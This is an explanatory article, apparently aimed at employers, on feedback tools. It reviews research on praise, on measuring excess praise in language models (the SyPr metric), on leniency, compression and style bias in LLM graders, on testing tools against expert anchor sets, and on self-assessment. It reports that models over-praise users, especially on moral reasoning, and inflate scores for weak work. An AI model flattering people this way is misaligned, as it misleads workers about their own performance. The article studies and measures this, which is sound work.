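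A later experiment gives only partial support. In *Parental praise and children's exploration*, Brummelman, Grapsas and van der Kooij (2022) had 202 children copy lines in virtual reality while a parent gave modest praise ("You did well!"), inflated praise ("You did *incredibly* well!") or none. After a failure, modest praise made children with lower self-esteem slightly more likely to try new movements and those with higher self-esteem slightly less likely. The effect of inflated praise did not clearly depend on self-esteem, so the harm found in 2014 did not reappear, though trying new movements isn't the same as choosing a harder task. Modest praise still looks like the safer default for a tool that doesn't know how confident its reader is.

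### Wise feedback and praise at work

Someone who receives criticism may need reassurance more than praise. Wise feedback pairs criticism with a statement of high standards and an assurance that the person can meet them. Geoffrey Cohen, Claude Steele and Lee Ross tested it on Black and White undergraduates in *The Mentor's Dilemma* (1999). Black students responded less favourably than White students to bare criticism of their writing, but responded as favourably when the reviewer added both the high standards and the assurance. Softening the criticism with praise worked less well. In *Breaking the Cycle of Mistrust* (2014), by David Yeager and colleagues, teachers attached a similar note to seventh graders' essays. The note made pupils more likely to revise and, in a second experiment, improved their final drafts. The effects were generally larger for Black pupils.

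These were small experiments with students, and the assurance seems to help mainly people who have reason to distrust the person judging them. Many employees distrust the software that scores them, so the idea is worth testing at work. But a program's statement that it believes in someone isn't very convincing, so the assurance should rest on evidence, such as an earlier report in which the same analyst met the standard.

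Evidence on praise in paid work is scarce. For *Employee Recognition and Performance* (2016), Christiane Bradler and colleagues hired more than 300 people for a three-hour data-entry job. After two hours, they publicly recognised some workers in randomly chosen groups. Performance rose, especially when only the best performers were recognised, and most of the gain came from workers who were not recognised. Selective praise may have shown them what good performance looked like. However, the recognition was public, unexpected and followed by only an hour of work, while a feedback tool may comment privately on every task for years.

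### Measuring excess praise in a language model

Someone who builds or buys a feedback tool needs to know whether it praises too much. Counting compliments isn't enough, because some work deserves them. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a three-step measure, SyPr, that compares the praise in a response with the praise the situation warrants.

The first step measures observed praise. A language model reads the response sentence by sentence and decides whether each sentence praises the person ("You're brilliant"), the process ("You thought this through carefully") or the outcome ("That's a strong argument"), or isn't praise at all. It also gives each piece of praise an intensity, *m*, between 0 and 1. Observed praise for a target *t* is the sum of the intensities:

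*P*ₜ = Σ *m*, over all sentences that praise target *t*.

Encouragement such as "Keep trying" doesn't count, but "That's correct" counts as very mild praise. Henderlong and Lepper would call it mere acknowledgement.

The second step estimates warranted praise from the quality of the work, *V*, and the quality one would expect from this person, *E*, both between 0 and 1. The difference is Δ = *V* − *E*, and warranted praise is

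*W*ₜ = *α* / (1 + e^−(*β*₀ + *β*₁Δ)).

This is a logistic curve, the same S-shaped curve that preference training uses to turn reward scores into probabilities. *α* sets the maximum amount of praise, *β*₀ sets how much praise someone deserves for exactly meeting expectations, and *β*₁ sets how quickly praise grows as the work exceeds them.

The third step subtracts warranted from observed praise for each target, treats negative results as zero and adds up the rest using a weight *λ* for each target:

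*X*ₜ = max(0, *P*ₜ − *W*ₜ)

SyPr = *λ*(person) × *X*(person) + *λ*(process) × *X*(process) + *λ*(outcome) × *X*(outcome).

### One report from two analysts

Suppose a junior and a senior analyst each submit the same mediocre market report, which scores 0.5 on the firm's rubric. The firm expects 0.3 from the junior and 0.8 from the senior. The tool tells both, "The summary is clear. The market analysis is strong." Both sentences praise the outcome, the first with an intensity of 0.3 and the second with 0.5. The parameters, invented for this example, are *α* = 2, *β*₀ = −1, *β*₁ = 4 and an outcome weight of 0.3.

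| | Junior analyst | Senior analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Quality minus expectation, Δ | 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 | 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3 |
| Warranted praise, *W* | 2 / (1 + e^0.2) ≈ 0.90 | 2 / (1 + e^2.2) ≈ 0.20 |
| Observed praise, *P* | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Excess, *X* | 0 | 0.60 |
| SyPr score | 0 | 0.18 |

The comment is acceptable for the junior and excessive for the senior, which matches the intuition that a beginner deserves more encouragement. But the market analysis is not strong, whoever wrote it. SyPr measures only whether the amount of praise suits the person, so false praise can get a perfect score.

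### How well the measure matches human judgement

To set the real parameters, two of the researchers labelled the praise in 1,000 responses from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as warranted or excessive. They fitted SyPr to some of these labels and tested it on the rest. They also recruited two American school educators with more than 30 years of classroom experience, who received a definition of praise but no training in the method.

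The results below are AUROC values, which measure the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen excessive response higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Method | Tested on the researchers' labels | Tested on the educators' labels |
|---|---|---|
| General model grader (GPT-5.4) | 0.700 | 0.699 |
| Amount of praise alone | 0.851 | 0.758 |
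| Praise compared with quality of work | 0.863 | – |
| Full SyPr, including expected ability | 0.919 | 0.843 |

Asking a model whether a response flatters the user therefore works rather poorly, even when the model is given the whole conversation. On the researchers' labels, most of SyPr's advantage comes from adding up the praise sentence by sentence. Including expected ability raises the score of the version that considers only quality by another 0.056. The advantage of context is smaller when SyPr is applied to a new model. With parameters fitted to GPT-5.4's responses and tested on Claude's, full SyPr scored 0.815, compared with 0.785 for the amount of praise alone.

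People don't agree closely on how much praise is excessive. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.742 between the two researchers, 0.581 between the two educators, and 0.454 on average between an educator and the researchers. Managers in a bank may well have different norms, so an employer should have its own managers label a few hundred comments before adopting anyone else's parameters. Vennemeyer and colleagues did not test whether reducing excess praise improves anyone's work.

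### How much current models over-praise

Vennemeyer and colleagues ran four models through 13,200 test situations, in which users with different backgrounds offered answers of varying quality. SyPr found excess praise in 32.3% of responses from DeepSeek V4 Flash, 29.0% from Qwen3 30B, 15.1% from GPT-5.4 and 12.0% from Claude Sonnet 4.6. Half of the situations ended with the question "What do you think?". GPT-5.4's reported rates are 15.2% with the question and 7.1% without it, which would average about 11%, not 15.1%. It is therefore unclear whether GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 over-praises less.

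The subject made a much larger difference. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, SyPr found excess praise in 41.9% of responses on moral reasoning and 0.3% on chemistry. For moral reasoning, the rate was 53.9% for GPT-5.4 and 67.7% for DeepSeek. Human labels on a smaller sample show the same pattern, but a less extreme one for Claude:

| Subject | Claude Sonnet 4.6, by SyPr | Claude Sonnet 4.6, by human label | GPT-5.4, by human label |
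|---|---|---|---|
| Moral reasoning | 41.9% | 29.6% | 49.6% |
| Economics questions | 1.3% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Chemistry questions | 0.3% | 5.7% | 1.0% |

Unlike the chemistry and economics questions, the moral questions had no answer key. Most of the work that employers want feedback on, such as reports, negotiations and difficult calls, has none either. A vendor's proof that its tool doesn't flatter people about arithmetic is therefore weak evidence that it won't flatter them about this work.

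The models also adjusted their praise far too little to the work. For GPT-5.4, warranted praise rose about 200-fold, from 0.04 in the tenth of situations that warranted least praise to 8.12 in the tenth that warranted most, while observed praise rose only from 0.43 to 1.87. The models most often overpraised insight, calling an ordinary contribution nuanced or profound. They overpraised task completion much less often. Asking "What do you think?" raised the rate of excess praise in all four models, which is a problem for a feedback tool because its only job is to evaluate work. An employer could begin by searching its tool's comments for words like "insightful" and checking whether the work justifies them.

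### Two limits at work

SyPr does not penalise missing praise. Negative differences count as zero, so a tool that never praises anyone gets a perfect score. Training a model only to minimise SyPr could therefore produce one that never acknowledges good work. People who are used to praise may take its absence as a sign of failure.

Reversing the formula to penalise praise below *W* would not fix this. Each sentence can contribute at most 1, so reaching a warranted level of 8.12 would take at least nine sentences of praise, nearly all at full intensity, which is too much. The labels recorded only whether praise was excessive, so the fitted curve shows roughly how much praise people will tolerate, not how much they need. To detect too little praise, an employer would have to ask its reviewers a separate question, such as whether the comment failed to acknowledge something the employee did well.

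Tying praise to expected ability is the more serious problem at work. In the example, the firm expects little of the junior analyst, so she hears that a mediocre analysis is strong. If she believes it, she has no reason to improve, and her next mediocre analysis will seem to confirm the low expectation.

Inflated praise can make the person who receives it seem less able. Schoneveld and Brummelman (2023), in *You did incredibly well!*, asked 106 primary school teachers to respond to imaginary pupils who had all earned top grades. The teachers, presumably meaning to be kind, inflated 23% of their praise for pupils from poor families and 14% for pupils from rich ones. In a second experiment, 63 children read about two pupils with the same test score, one of whom received inflated praise and the other modest praise. Most of the children (79%) judged the pupil who received inflated praise to be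 less smart.

Software could make the same mistake on a larger scale, especially if it guesses ability from how people write. In the SyPr tests, GPT-5.4 estimated that a mathematics professor would get 72% of economics questions right when the user stated the profession, but only 22% when it had to infer ability from a conversation. With the fitted parameters, the lower estimate would raise the praise warranted by a correct answer from 1.49 to 2.82 units per target. Software could plausibly misjudge an employee who writes in a second language in a similar way.

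The simplest remedy is to set *E* by the written standard for the job and apply it to everyone who does that job. In the researchers' test, ignoring individual ability lowered AUROC from 0.919 to 0.863, which seems a small loss for keeping guesses about each employee out of the tool. A beginner can still get credit for improving on her own earlier work. The comment to the junior analyst might then read: "Our standard is to compare competitors' prices, and this report lists four competitors without prices. Your March report compared two of them correctly. Add the same comparison for all four."

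## Checking that the tool rates work accurately

Even specific feedback with the right amount of praise misleads people if the rating behind it is wrong. Managers' ratings are a rather poor measure of performance, so agreement with them is weak evidence that a tool rates work accurately.

### How much a human rating depends on the rater

A boss's rating of an employee may depend more on the boss's own tendencies than on the employee's performance. *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings* (Scullen, Mount and Goff, 2000) analysed two sets of ratings, covering 2,350 and 2,142 managers. Two bosses, two peers and two subordinates rated each manager, and the managers also rated themselves. Raters' personal tendencies accounted for 62% of the variance in one set and 53% in the other. The managers' performance accounted for only 21% and 25%, and most of the rest was random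 error.

Some of the rater's share may be real information, though. One boss may see an employee mainly with clients while another sees her organising deliveries, and she may be better at one than the other. Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues, in *The Implications of Unconfounding Multisource Performance Ratings* (2020), also questioned the statistical method behind the 2000 figures. They analysed ratings of 734 managers in Britain and separated the effect of the individual rater from that of the rater's role, such as boss or peer. Individual raters accounted for only 4% to 17% of the variance, while roles accounted for 31% to 58%.

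However, most appraisals come from a single supervisor. In *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*, Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues looked only at the supervisors in the same data. Rater effects again made up about half of the variance or more. The reliability of the overall ratings, meaning the share of their variance that other supervisors would reproduce, was about 0.50, close to the classic estimate of 0.52. If roughly a third of the differences between raters reflects real differences in what they saw, reliability rises to between 0.66 and 0.69. The one-third figure comes from assessment centres, where candidates perform staged exercises, so it is only a guess for ordinary jobs.

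Because one manager's ratings have a reliability of 0.52, even a perfect tool would be expected to correlate with them at only about √0.52 ≈ 0.72. A tool that correlates at 0.9 has probably learned that manager's habits. Separate scores for qualities such as teamwork and communication are even less useful as a target, because they explained less than 3% of the variance in supervisors' overall ratings. A tool trained on them would mostly reproduce one general impression several times.

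### What calibration committees change

At many large firms, a committee of more senior managers runs the calibration meetings and can change the ratings. Demeré, Sedatole and Woods (2019) studied such committees at a multinational company over three years in *The Role of Calibration Committees in Subjective Performance Evaluation Systems*. The committees changed about a quarter of the ratings. According to the researchers' summary in Strategic Finance, *Employee Appraisals and the Calibration Process*, about 80% of the changes were downward, so the committees lowered roughly 20% of all ratings and raised roughly 5%.

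The committees' changes to supervisors' ratings made the ratings more consistent between supervisors and less lenient, but also bunched them around the middle, which makes it harder to identify the best people. Supervisors generally adjusted their later ratings in the direction of these changes. The committees interfered less with the ratings of employees far below them in the hierarchy, presumably because they knew less about these people's work.

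Committees also change the ratings managers submit before the committee meets. *How calibration committees can mitigate performance evaluation bias* (2020) describes a professional service firm where supervisors who strategically inflated ratings received lower ratings themselves. But *Calibration Committees and Rating Distribution Guidance Effects on Leniency Bias* reports an online experiment in which some supervisors rated more leniently when they expected a committee of their peers, perhaps to leave room for cuts. An employer will therefore get a different result if it tests its tool against ratings from before the committee met instead of the final ratings.

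### Model graders raise the weakest work most

Model graders can be lenient too. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, reviewed 1,441 papers submitted to the AI conferences ICLR and NeurIPS. Its average score was 6.86 out of 10, compared with 5.70 from human reviewers. The difference depended heavily on how highly humans had rated the paper. At ICLR, the model's scores averaged 2.48 points above the human rating for papers that humans had rated 3.5, but 0.34 points below it for papers they had rated 7.5. This narrowing of the scale is called range compression.

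Compression matters most for the weakest performers because it hides how much they need to improve. GPT-5-mini gave a score of 5 or more to 479 of 500 papers that ICLR had rejected. A firm that got similar results and offered coaching to everyone who scored below 5 would miss nearly everyone it meant to help. The strongest performers lose much less from a score that is a third of a point too low. In Cochrane's trials, feedback also produced larger gains where performance was initially poor, so weak performers probably benefit most from an accurate rating.

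Part of this pattern is regression to the mean, which would also appear with a second human panel. If 60% of the variance in the human averages reflected the papers themselves, a second panel would score a paper rated 3.5 about 0.9 points higher (0.4 × (5.70 − 3.5)). The remaining 1.6 points would be the model's leniency.

Telling the model to be stricter doesn't solve the problem. Zhu and colleagues tried three instructions, one with a reference paper for each score, one without references, and one that told the model to be a tough evaluator.

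| Instruction | Scored 3 | Scored 5 | Scored 6 | Scored 8 | Resulting average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With reference papers | 3% | 15% | 32% | 50% | 6.8 |
| Without reference papers | 1% | 2% | 31% | 66% | 7.3 |
| Tough evaluator | 7% | 13% | 73% | 7% | 5.8 |

The tough instruction brought the tool's average score close to the human average, but it did so by making the tool give nearly three-quarters of the papers the same score. An employer who checked only the average would think the tool had improved.

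Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, found that models' scores were compressed toward the middle at both ends of the scale. They asked models to score 597 clock drawings, which are used to test for cognitive impairment, from 0 to 5. GPT-5 came within one point of the human score for 92% of the drawings, but it gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 that humans scored 0, and a 5 to only 22 of the 100 that humans scored 5.

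Errors at the end of a scale can only go towards the middle, so some of this is unavoidable. However, a conventional image model trained on scored drawings rated only 25.6% of drawings too close to the middle, compared with 34.0% for GPT-5. Showing 30 scored examples to GPT-5 raised its accuracy from 22% to 52% on the best drawings, but only from 35% to 41% on the worst. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models learn people's reluctance to give extreme ratings through preference training, but they did not test this.

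### Newer models and confident wording

Some newer models are much less lenient. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, compared three models with human reviewers on 300 ICLR papers. The conference had rejected a third of them, accepted a third as posters and chosen a third for talks, its higher category. These are the median scores:

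| Conference decision | Human reviewers | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 4.0 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Poster | 5.3 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Talk | 6.5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 no longer overrate the rejected papers, but none of the models separates the best papers from the acceptable ones. The comparison slightly favours the human scores, because the organisers see them before choosing the talks. Still, the last two rows should worry a firm that wants to use such a tool to find its top performers.

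Leniency also varies a lot between models. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), five models and 26 payment-industry experts scored written explanations of the risks of different kinds of merchant. The models' scores averaged 0.46 points higher than the experts' on a 10-point scale, though GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet came closest to the experts. *Style Over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, in which average scores for nearly identical sets of papers ranged from 3.6 with GPT-5.5 to 8.0 with Qwen3 VL. If a vendor replaces one model with another, everyone's score could move by several points even if their work hasn't changed.

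Macharla Vasu and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether models reward style. They used Claude Opus 5 to rewrite 504 papers in a confident and a cautious style, with instructions to keep the scientific content the same. All six models they tested tended to score the confident version higher. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the confident version higher for 40% of papers and the cautious version higher for 6%, and gave the rest equal scores. In 21% of cases it would have accepted only the confident version. The effect was much smaller for GPT-5.5, whose average score was 3.6 for the confident versions and 3.5 for the cautious ones.

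This result is relevant to any tool that reads self-reviews or reports, because an employee who writes "I think we may have cut delays" could score lower than a colleague who describes the same outcome with more certainty. However, caution is arguably part of the content, since "this may reduce errors" is a weaker claim than "this reduces errors". The cautious versions also contained about nine times as many hedging words as the originals, and few people would naturally hedge that much.

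Versions written in the style of native and non-native speakers received nearly the same scores. This is reassuring, but the non-native versions were still grammatical, publishable English. The result doesn't cover grammatical mistakes or accents in recorded calls.

Close agreement with people doesn't rule out this kind of bias. On the original papers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with human reviewers more closely (0.882) than they agreed with each other (0.835), yet it had the strongest preference for confident wording of the six models.

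### How far this evidence applies to appraisals

Most of this evidence comes from conference papers, clinical drawings and risk assessments. An analyst's report is fairly similar to a paper, but a sales call or a year of teamwork is not, so the exact figures may not apply to workplace feedback.

*How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (2026) used employee profiles but measured how socially appealing each person seemed, not how well they worked. Average ratings from 14 models and from human participants correlated at 0.98, and the correlation was about the same after the researchers swapped the gender in each profile. The confidence interval, from 0.835 to 0.998, implies that the correlation was calculated from only about six profiles. The models rated the least appealing profiles about half a point lower than people did, the opposite of what GPT-5-mini did with weak papers.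 Employers therefore can't assume that a tool will be lenient towards their weakest staff.

Hiring tests have also found gender bias in different directions. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), set in Japan, five models together scored candidates with women's names 0.162 points higher than identically qualified candidates with men's names. The difference was clear for GPT-4o but not for Llama 3.3. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), assertive wording in a job advert lowered women's scores by 0.82 points on a 10-point scale and had no clear effect on men's. The direction seems to depend on the model and the text, so each employer has to test its own tool on its own material.

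### Testing a tool against an anchor set

An anchor set is a collection of real work that several experts have scored, so that its scores can serve as the agreed standard. An employer can use one as follows:

1. Choose work that covers the whole range of quality. Include more very weak and very strong examples than a random sample would contain, because compression shows up there.
2. Have several experts score each piece independently against the written standard, without seeing the worker's name or the tool's score. Average their scores.
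3. Run the tool several times on each piece, and record both the average and the spread.
4. Calculate the tool's mean bias, rank correlation and weighted kappa.
5. Examine the errors separately for each score band and each group of workers.
6. Fit a correction, then test it on fresh work.

The number of experts matters because one person's score is so unreliable. If a single rating has a reliability of *r*, the average of *k* ratings has a reliability of

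*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

If the ratings of any two experts correlate at *r* = 0.52, the average of three experts' ratings has a reliability of 0.76, and the average of five has 0.84. Experts who score the same recording should agree more closely, because they see the same performance. Jackson and colleagues cite provisional estimates of about 0.80 for pairs of raters who watch the same person at the same time. If the experts still disagree widely, the employer should rewrite the standard before testing any software against it.

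Running the tool several times on the same work shows how much its scores vary by chance. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues had models review the same paper ten times, the standard deviation of the scores was about 0.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Averaging the scores from several runs reduces this variation.

*Mean bias* is the average of the tool's score minus the experts' score, and a positive value means the tool is lenient. *Rank correlation* measures whether the tool puts the work in the same order as the experts. It runs from −1 (reversed) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical order). If no two scores are equal, it is

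*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*D*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *D* is the difference between a piece's two ranks and *n* is the number of pieces.

*Weighted kappa* measures agreement on the scores themselves and counts large errors more heavily. In its most common form it is

*κ* = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error if one paired the two sets of scores at random).

Leniency, compression and poor ranking all lower this measure, so it is a good overall check but doesn't show which of these problems a tool has. It also tends to rise when the anchor set covers a wider range of quality, so two tools can be compared only on the same set.

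The fifth step is needed because these figures hide errors that affect only some people. A tool could rate native speakers 5 points too high and everyone else 5 points too low, and still have no bias on average if the two groups were the same size. Checking a small group may take more data than employers expect. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 12 points on a 100-point scale, an employer can estimate the mean bias to within about 2.4 points from 100 pieces of work, but only to within about 5 points from 25.

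Comparing groups can't reveal a bias that the experts share. The employer can test for one by changing only the name, the gender or the confidence of the wording in a piece of work and running the tool again. The score should not change by more than it does between repeated runs on the unchanged work. Work that staff wrote with AI should be checked separately, since some model graders favour model-written text.

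### Two tools, one of which is easy to repair

Suppose experts score each of eight calls out of 100, and an employer tries two tools on the same calls. The numbers are invented. The corrected columns are explained below.

| Call | Experts | Tool A | Tool A, corrected | Tool B | Tool B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 62 | 26 | 58 | 56 |
| 2 | 30 | 60 | 22 | 52 | 54 |
| 3 | 40 | 71 | 43 | 30 | 43 |
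| 4 | 50 | 74 | 49 | 64 | 59 |
| 5 | 60 | 81 | 63 | 38 | 47 |
| 6 | 70 | 84 | 69 | 80 | 67 |
| 7 | 80 | 91 | 82 | 46 | 51 |
| 8 | 90 | 93 | 86 | 72 | 63 |

Tool A is lenient. Its scores average 77, while the experts' average 55, and it overrates the worst call by 42 points but the best by only 3. Tool B's scores have the same average as the experts'. A buyer who looked only at mean bias would choose Tool B, and would have little reason to change their mind after comparing the average size of the error, which is 22 points for Tool A and 21 for Tool B.

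The simplest correction is to subtract 22 points from all of Tool A's scores. This removes the mean bias but not the compression, because the worst call would still get 40 when it deserves 20. A better correction also stretches the scale. Fitting a straight line that predicts the experts' scores from Tool A's gives

corrected score = 55 + 1.94 × (Tool A's score − 77).

The same method gives 55 + 0.48 × (Tool B's score − 55) for Tool B.

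| Measure | Tool A | Tool A, corrected | Tool B | Tool B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean bias | +22 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rank correlation | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Weighted kappa | 0.46 | 0.98 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Average size of error | 22 | 3.5 | 21 | 18 |

The correction fixes Tool A almost completely but can't fix Tool B, because a formula that keeps scores in the same order doesn't change the rank correlation. It can only pull Tool B's scores towards the average, which makes the errors slightly smaller and the scores less informative. Tool B needs a clearer standard, better information about the calls or a different model, and the employer should not use its scores until then.

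Stretching the scores magnifies chance variation as well. If Tool A's scores vary by 3 points between runs, the corrected scores vary by nearly 6. Stretching also can't separate pieces of work that the tool scores the same, so it would do little for a grader that gives 73% of papers a 6.

The corrected figures for Tool A overstate its accuracy, because the line was fitted and tested on the same eight calls. The employer should fit the correction on one part of the anchor set, then test it on new calls scored by experts. If the weakest of those calls still score too high, a curve or a lookup table may work better than a straight line. The employer should repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model or its instructions, since a correction fitted to one model could make the next one's scores less accurate.

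## Measuring and correcting how workers judge themselves

Once a tool's scores agree with those of experts, an employer can compare them with workers' own views of their performance. The two often differ, which affects how workers use feedback. An agent who thinks she already resolves nearly every case has little reason to read advice on resolving more, while one who underrates himself may keep asking for help he doesn't need.

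### How well people know their own performance

In 1982, Mabe and West pooled 55 studies and found an average correlation of 0.29 between people's ratings of their own ability and their performance. The correlations varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.25. *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) averaged 22 meta-analyses of academic, medical, sporting, vocational and other skills and also found a correlation of 0.29 overall, and 0.26 for vocational skills.

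If self-ratings and performance both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.29 between them means that of two randomly chosen colleagues, the one with the higher self-rating performs better about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Self-ratings were more accurate under some conditions than others:

| Condition | Average correlation | Opposite condition | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
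| People rate a specific skill | 0.28 | They rate a general ability | 0.18 |
| The performance measure is objective | 0.30 | Someone judges the performance | 0.22 |
| The task is familiar | 0.32 | It is unfamiliar | 0.26 |
| The task is simple | 0.32 | It is complex | 0.20 |
| People rate themselves after the task | 0.29 | They rate themselves before it | 0.27 |

Each row rests on between two and eight meta-analyses, and Zell and Krizan did not test whether chance could explain the differences. Still, most of the conditions that help also make it easier for people to see how they did. The highest correlation, 0.63, was for competence in a language, where speakers constantly find out whether others understand them. The lowest, 0.09, was for nonverbal skills such as reading faces, where people rarely learn whether they were right. A support agent who never hears whether the customer had to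 call back is in a similar position. Doing the task doesn't seem to be enough, because self-ratings were hardly more accurate afterward than before.

The correlation for judged performance may be low because supervisors' ratings are unreliable, and workers may know their judged performance as well as their objectively measured performance. A single supervisor's rating has a reliability of about 0.52. Correcting for this raises a correlation of 0.22 to 0.22 / √0.52 ≈ 0.31, about the same as for objective measures.

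Long professional training doesn't ensure accurate self-assessment either. Davis and colleagues (2006) systematically reviewed studies of physicians' self-assessments and found 20 comparisons with an outside measure of competence. Only 7 showed a positive relationship, and the other 13 showed little, none or an inverse one. In several of the studies, the least skilled and the most confident physicians judged themselves least accurately.

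### The Dunning–Kruger effect and what survives of it

The idea that the least competent people overrate themselves most comes from *Unskilled and unaware of it* (1999), by Justin Kruger and David Dunning. In four studies, students took tests of humour, grammar or logic and estimated how well they had done. Those in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning proposed that these students lacked the knowledge they needed both to answer correctly and to recognise their mistakes. For example, someone who doesn't know a rule of grammar will break it without noticing.

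A simpler explanation is that nearly everyone guesses they are somewhat above average, and that these guesses have little to do with skill. Weak performers would then overrate themselves the most even if they were no worse than others at judging their own ability. Scientific American describes a test that fit this pattern almost exactly. The lowest-scoring quarter of students guessed that they had beaten 62% of test-takers, and the highest-scoring quarter guessed 68%. By definition, people in the bottom quarter beat 12.5% of the others on average, and people in the top quarter beat 87.5%. The weakest students therefore overrated themselves by 49.5 points, and the strongest underrated themselves by 19.5. Almost all of this difference came from their scores, because their guesses were only 6 points apart.

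Regression to the mean adds to the pattern. Some people score in the bottom quarter because they had a bad day, and they will seem to have overrated themselves even if they judged their usual performance correctly.

In *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, Magnus and Peresetsky (2022) argue that the limits of the scale alone are enough to produce the effect. A student who usually scores 98 out of 100 can easily guess too low but can hardly guess too high. They asked 665 economics students in Moscow to predict their grade halfway through a statistics exam, and a model with no psychological component reproduced the usual Dunning–Kruger curve. However, the model fitted closely only when its typical prediction error was about 30 points, but the students' errors had a standard deviation of only 13. Only 14% of the students scored above 60, so few were near the upper limit.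 The limits probably contribute to the effect but don't explain all of it.

McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, tested the dual burden more directly. They gave 151 students and graduates 48 visual puzzles to measure their skill, then another 90 with a confidence rating after each. Using separate puzzles for the two purposes minimizes regression to the mean. The weaker participants were less confident than the stronger ones. Their confidence was a poorer guide to which answers were right, but only because they had less information about the puzzles. They used the information they had as efficiently as anyone else. Their overestimation of themselves came overwhelmingly from their low scores.

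*A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence* (Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths, 2021) reports two studies, each with about 4,000 participants, that support the view that low performers in grammar and logic are less able to tell whether their answers are correct. McIntosh and colleagues found something similar. The two groups disagree mainly about whether this causes low performers to overestimate themselves.

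Researchers still disagree about the Dunning–Kruger effect. Gignac and Zajenkowski reported in 2020 that people misjudge their intelligence by about the same amount at every level of intelligence, but *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski* (2023) attributes this result to the way the two researchers recoded the answers. Another paper reports no strong support for the effect in creativity (*No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity*).

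The pattern matters more to an employer than its cause. The weakest workers will usually have the largest gap between their self-rating and their score, and they have the least knowledge to draw on when working out what went wrong. They don't seem to be unusually arrogant, so a feedback tool has no reason to humble them. It should show them which pieces of work were wrong, because an overall score leaves them to find the mistakes themselves.

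### Bias, calibration curves and the Brier score

Rankings are a poor basis for self-assessment because a call-center agent's rank depends on colleagues whose calls she never hears. A tool can instead have her estimate the probability that a customer won't have to call again. Three measures then show how good her predictions are.

*Bias* is the average probability she states minus the proportion of predictions that come true. A positive number means overconfidence.

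A *calibration curve* groups a worker's predictions by the probability she stated and shows how often each group came true. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, describes perfect calibration as being right about 70% of the time when 70% confident, and likewise at every other level of confidence. Real curves can fall far short of this. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices who said they were 100% confident averaged about 35% accuracy without a language model and 45% with one.

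The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between each prediction *p* and its outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = Σ(*p* − *o*)² / *n*.

Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose an agent is 90% sure that she has resolved each of ten calls, and seven stay resolved. Her bias is 0.90 − 0.70 = +0.20. Each of the seven successes adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each of the three failures adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, so her Brier score is (0.07 + 2.43) / 10 = 0.25. She would have got the same score by saying 50% every time. The table compares her with two agents who had the same results but made different predictions.

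| Predictions | Bias | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on all ten calls | +0.20 | 0.25 |
| 70% on all ten calls | 0 | 0.21 |
| 90% on six calls, all of which stay resolved, and 40% on four, one of which does | 0 | 0.09 |

When someone always states the same probability *p* and a proportion *r* of the predictions come true, the Brier score equals

(*p* − *r*)² + *r*(1 − *r*).

For the overconfident agent this is 0.04 + 0.21. Correcting her bias removes only the 0.04. To reduce the 0.21, she must learn to tell which calls will come back, as the agent in the last row can. This skill is also more useful, because an agent who doubts a particular call can check the solution again before the customer hangs up.

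The same formula shows why the Brier score rewards honesty. If she believes the chance is *r*, she gets the best expected score by stating *r*.

Ten calls are too few to judge anyone. An agent who resolves 90% of her calls on average will resolve seven or fewer in about 7% of batches of ten. Even with 100 predictions, an observed rate of 70% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way.

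### Why a correlation and a bias can disagree

Suppose four agents resolve 50%, 60%, 70% and 80% of their calls. If they guess their own rates as 70%, 80%, 90% and 100%, the correlation between guesses and results is perfect, yet all four are overconfident by 20 points. If they guess 70%, 50%, 80% and 60%, the average bias and the correlation are both zero.

The average correlation of 0.29 therefore doesn't show that people overrate themselves, as Zell and Krizan point out. Other evidence suggests that they usually do, and *Flawed Self-Assessment*, a 2004 review by Dunning, Heath and Suls, concludes this for health, education and the workplace. The Moscow students, who could earn a bonus mark for an accurate prediction, were an exception. They guessed about 1 point too low on average, though individual students were often more than 10 points out.

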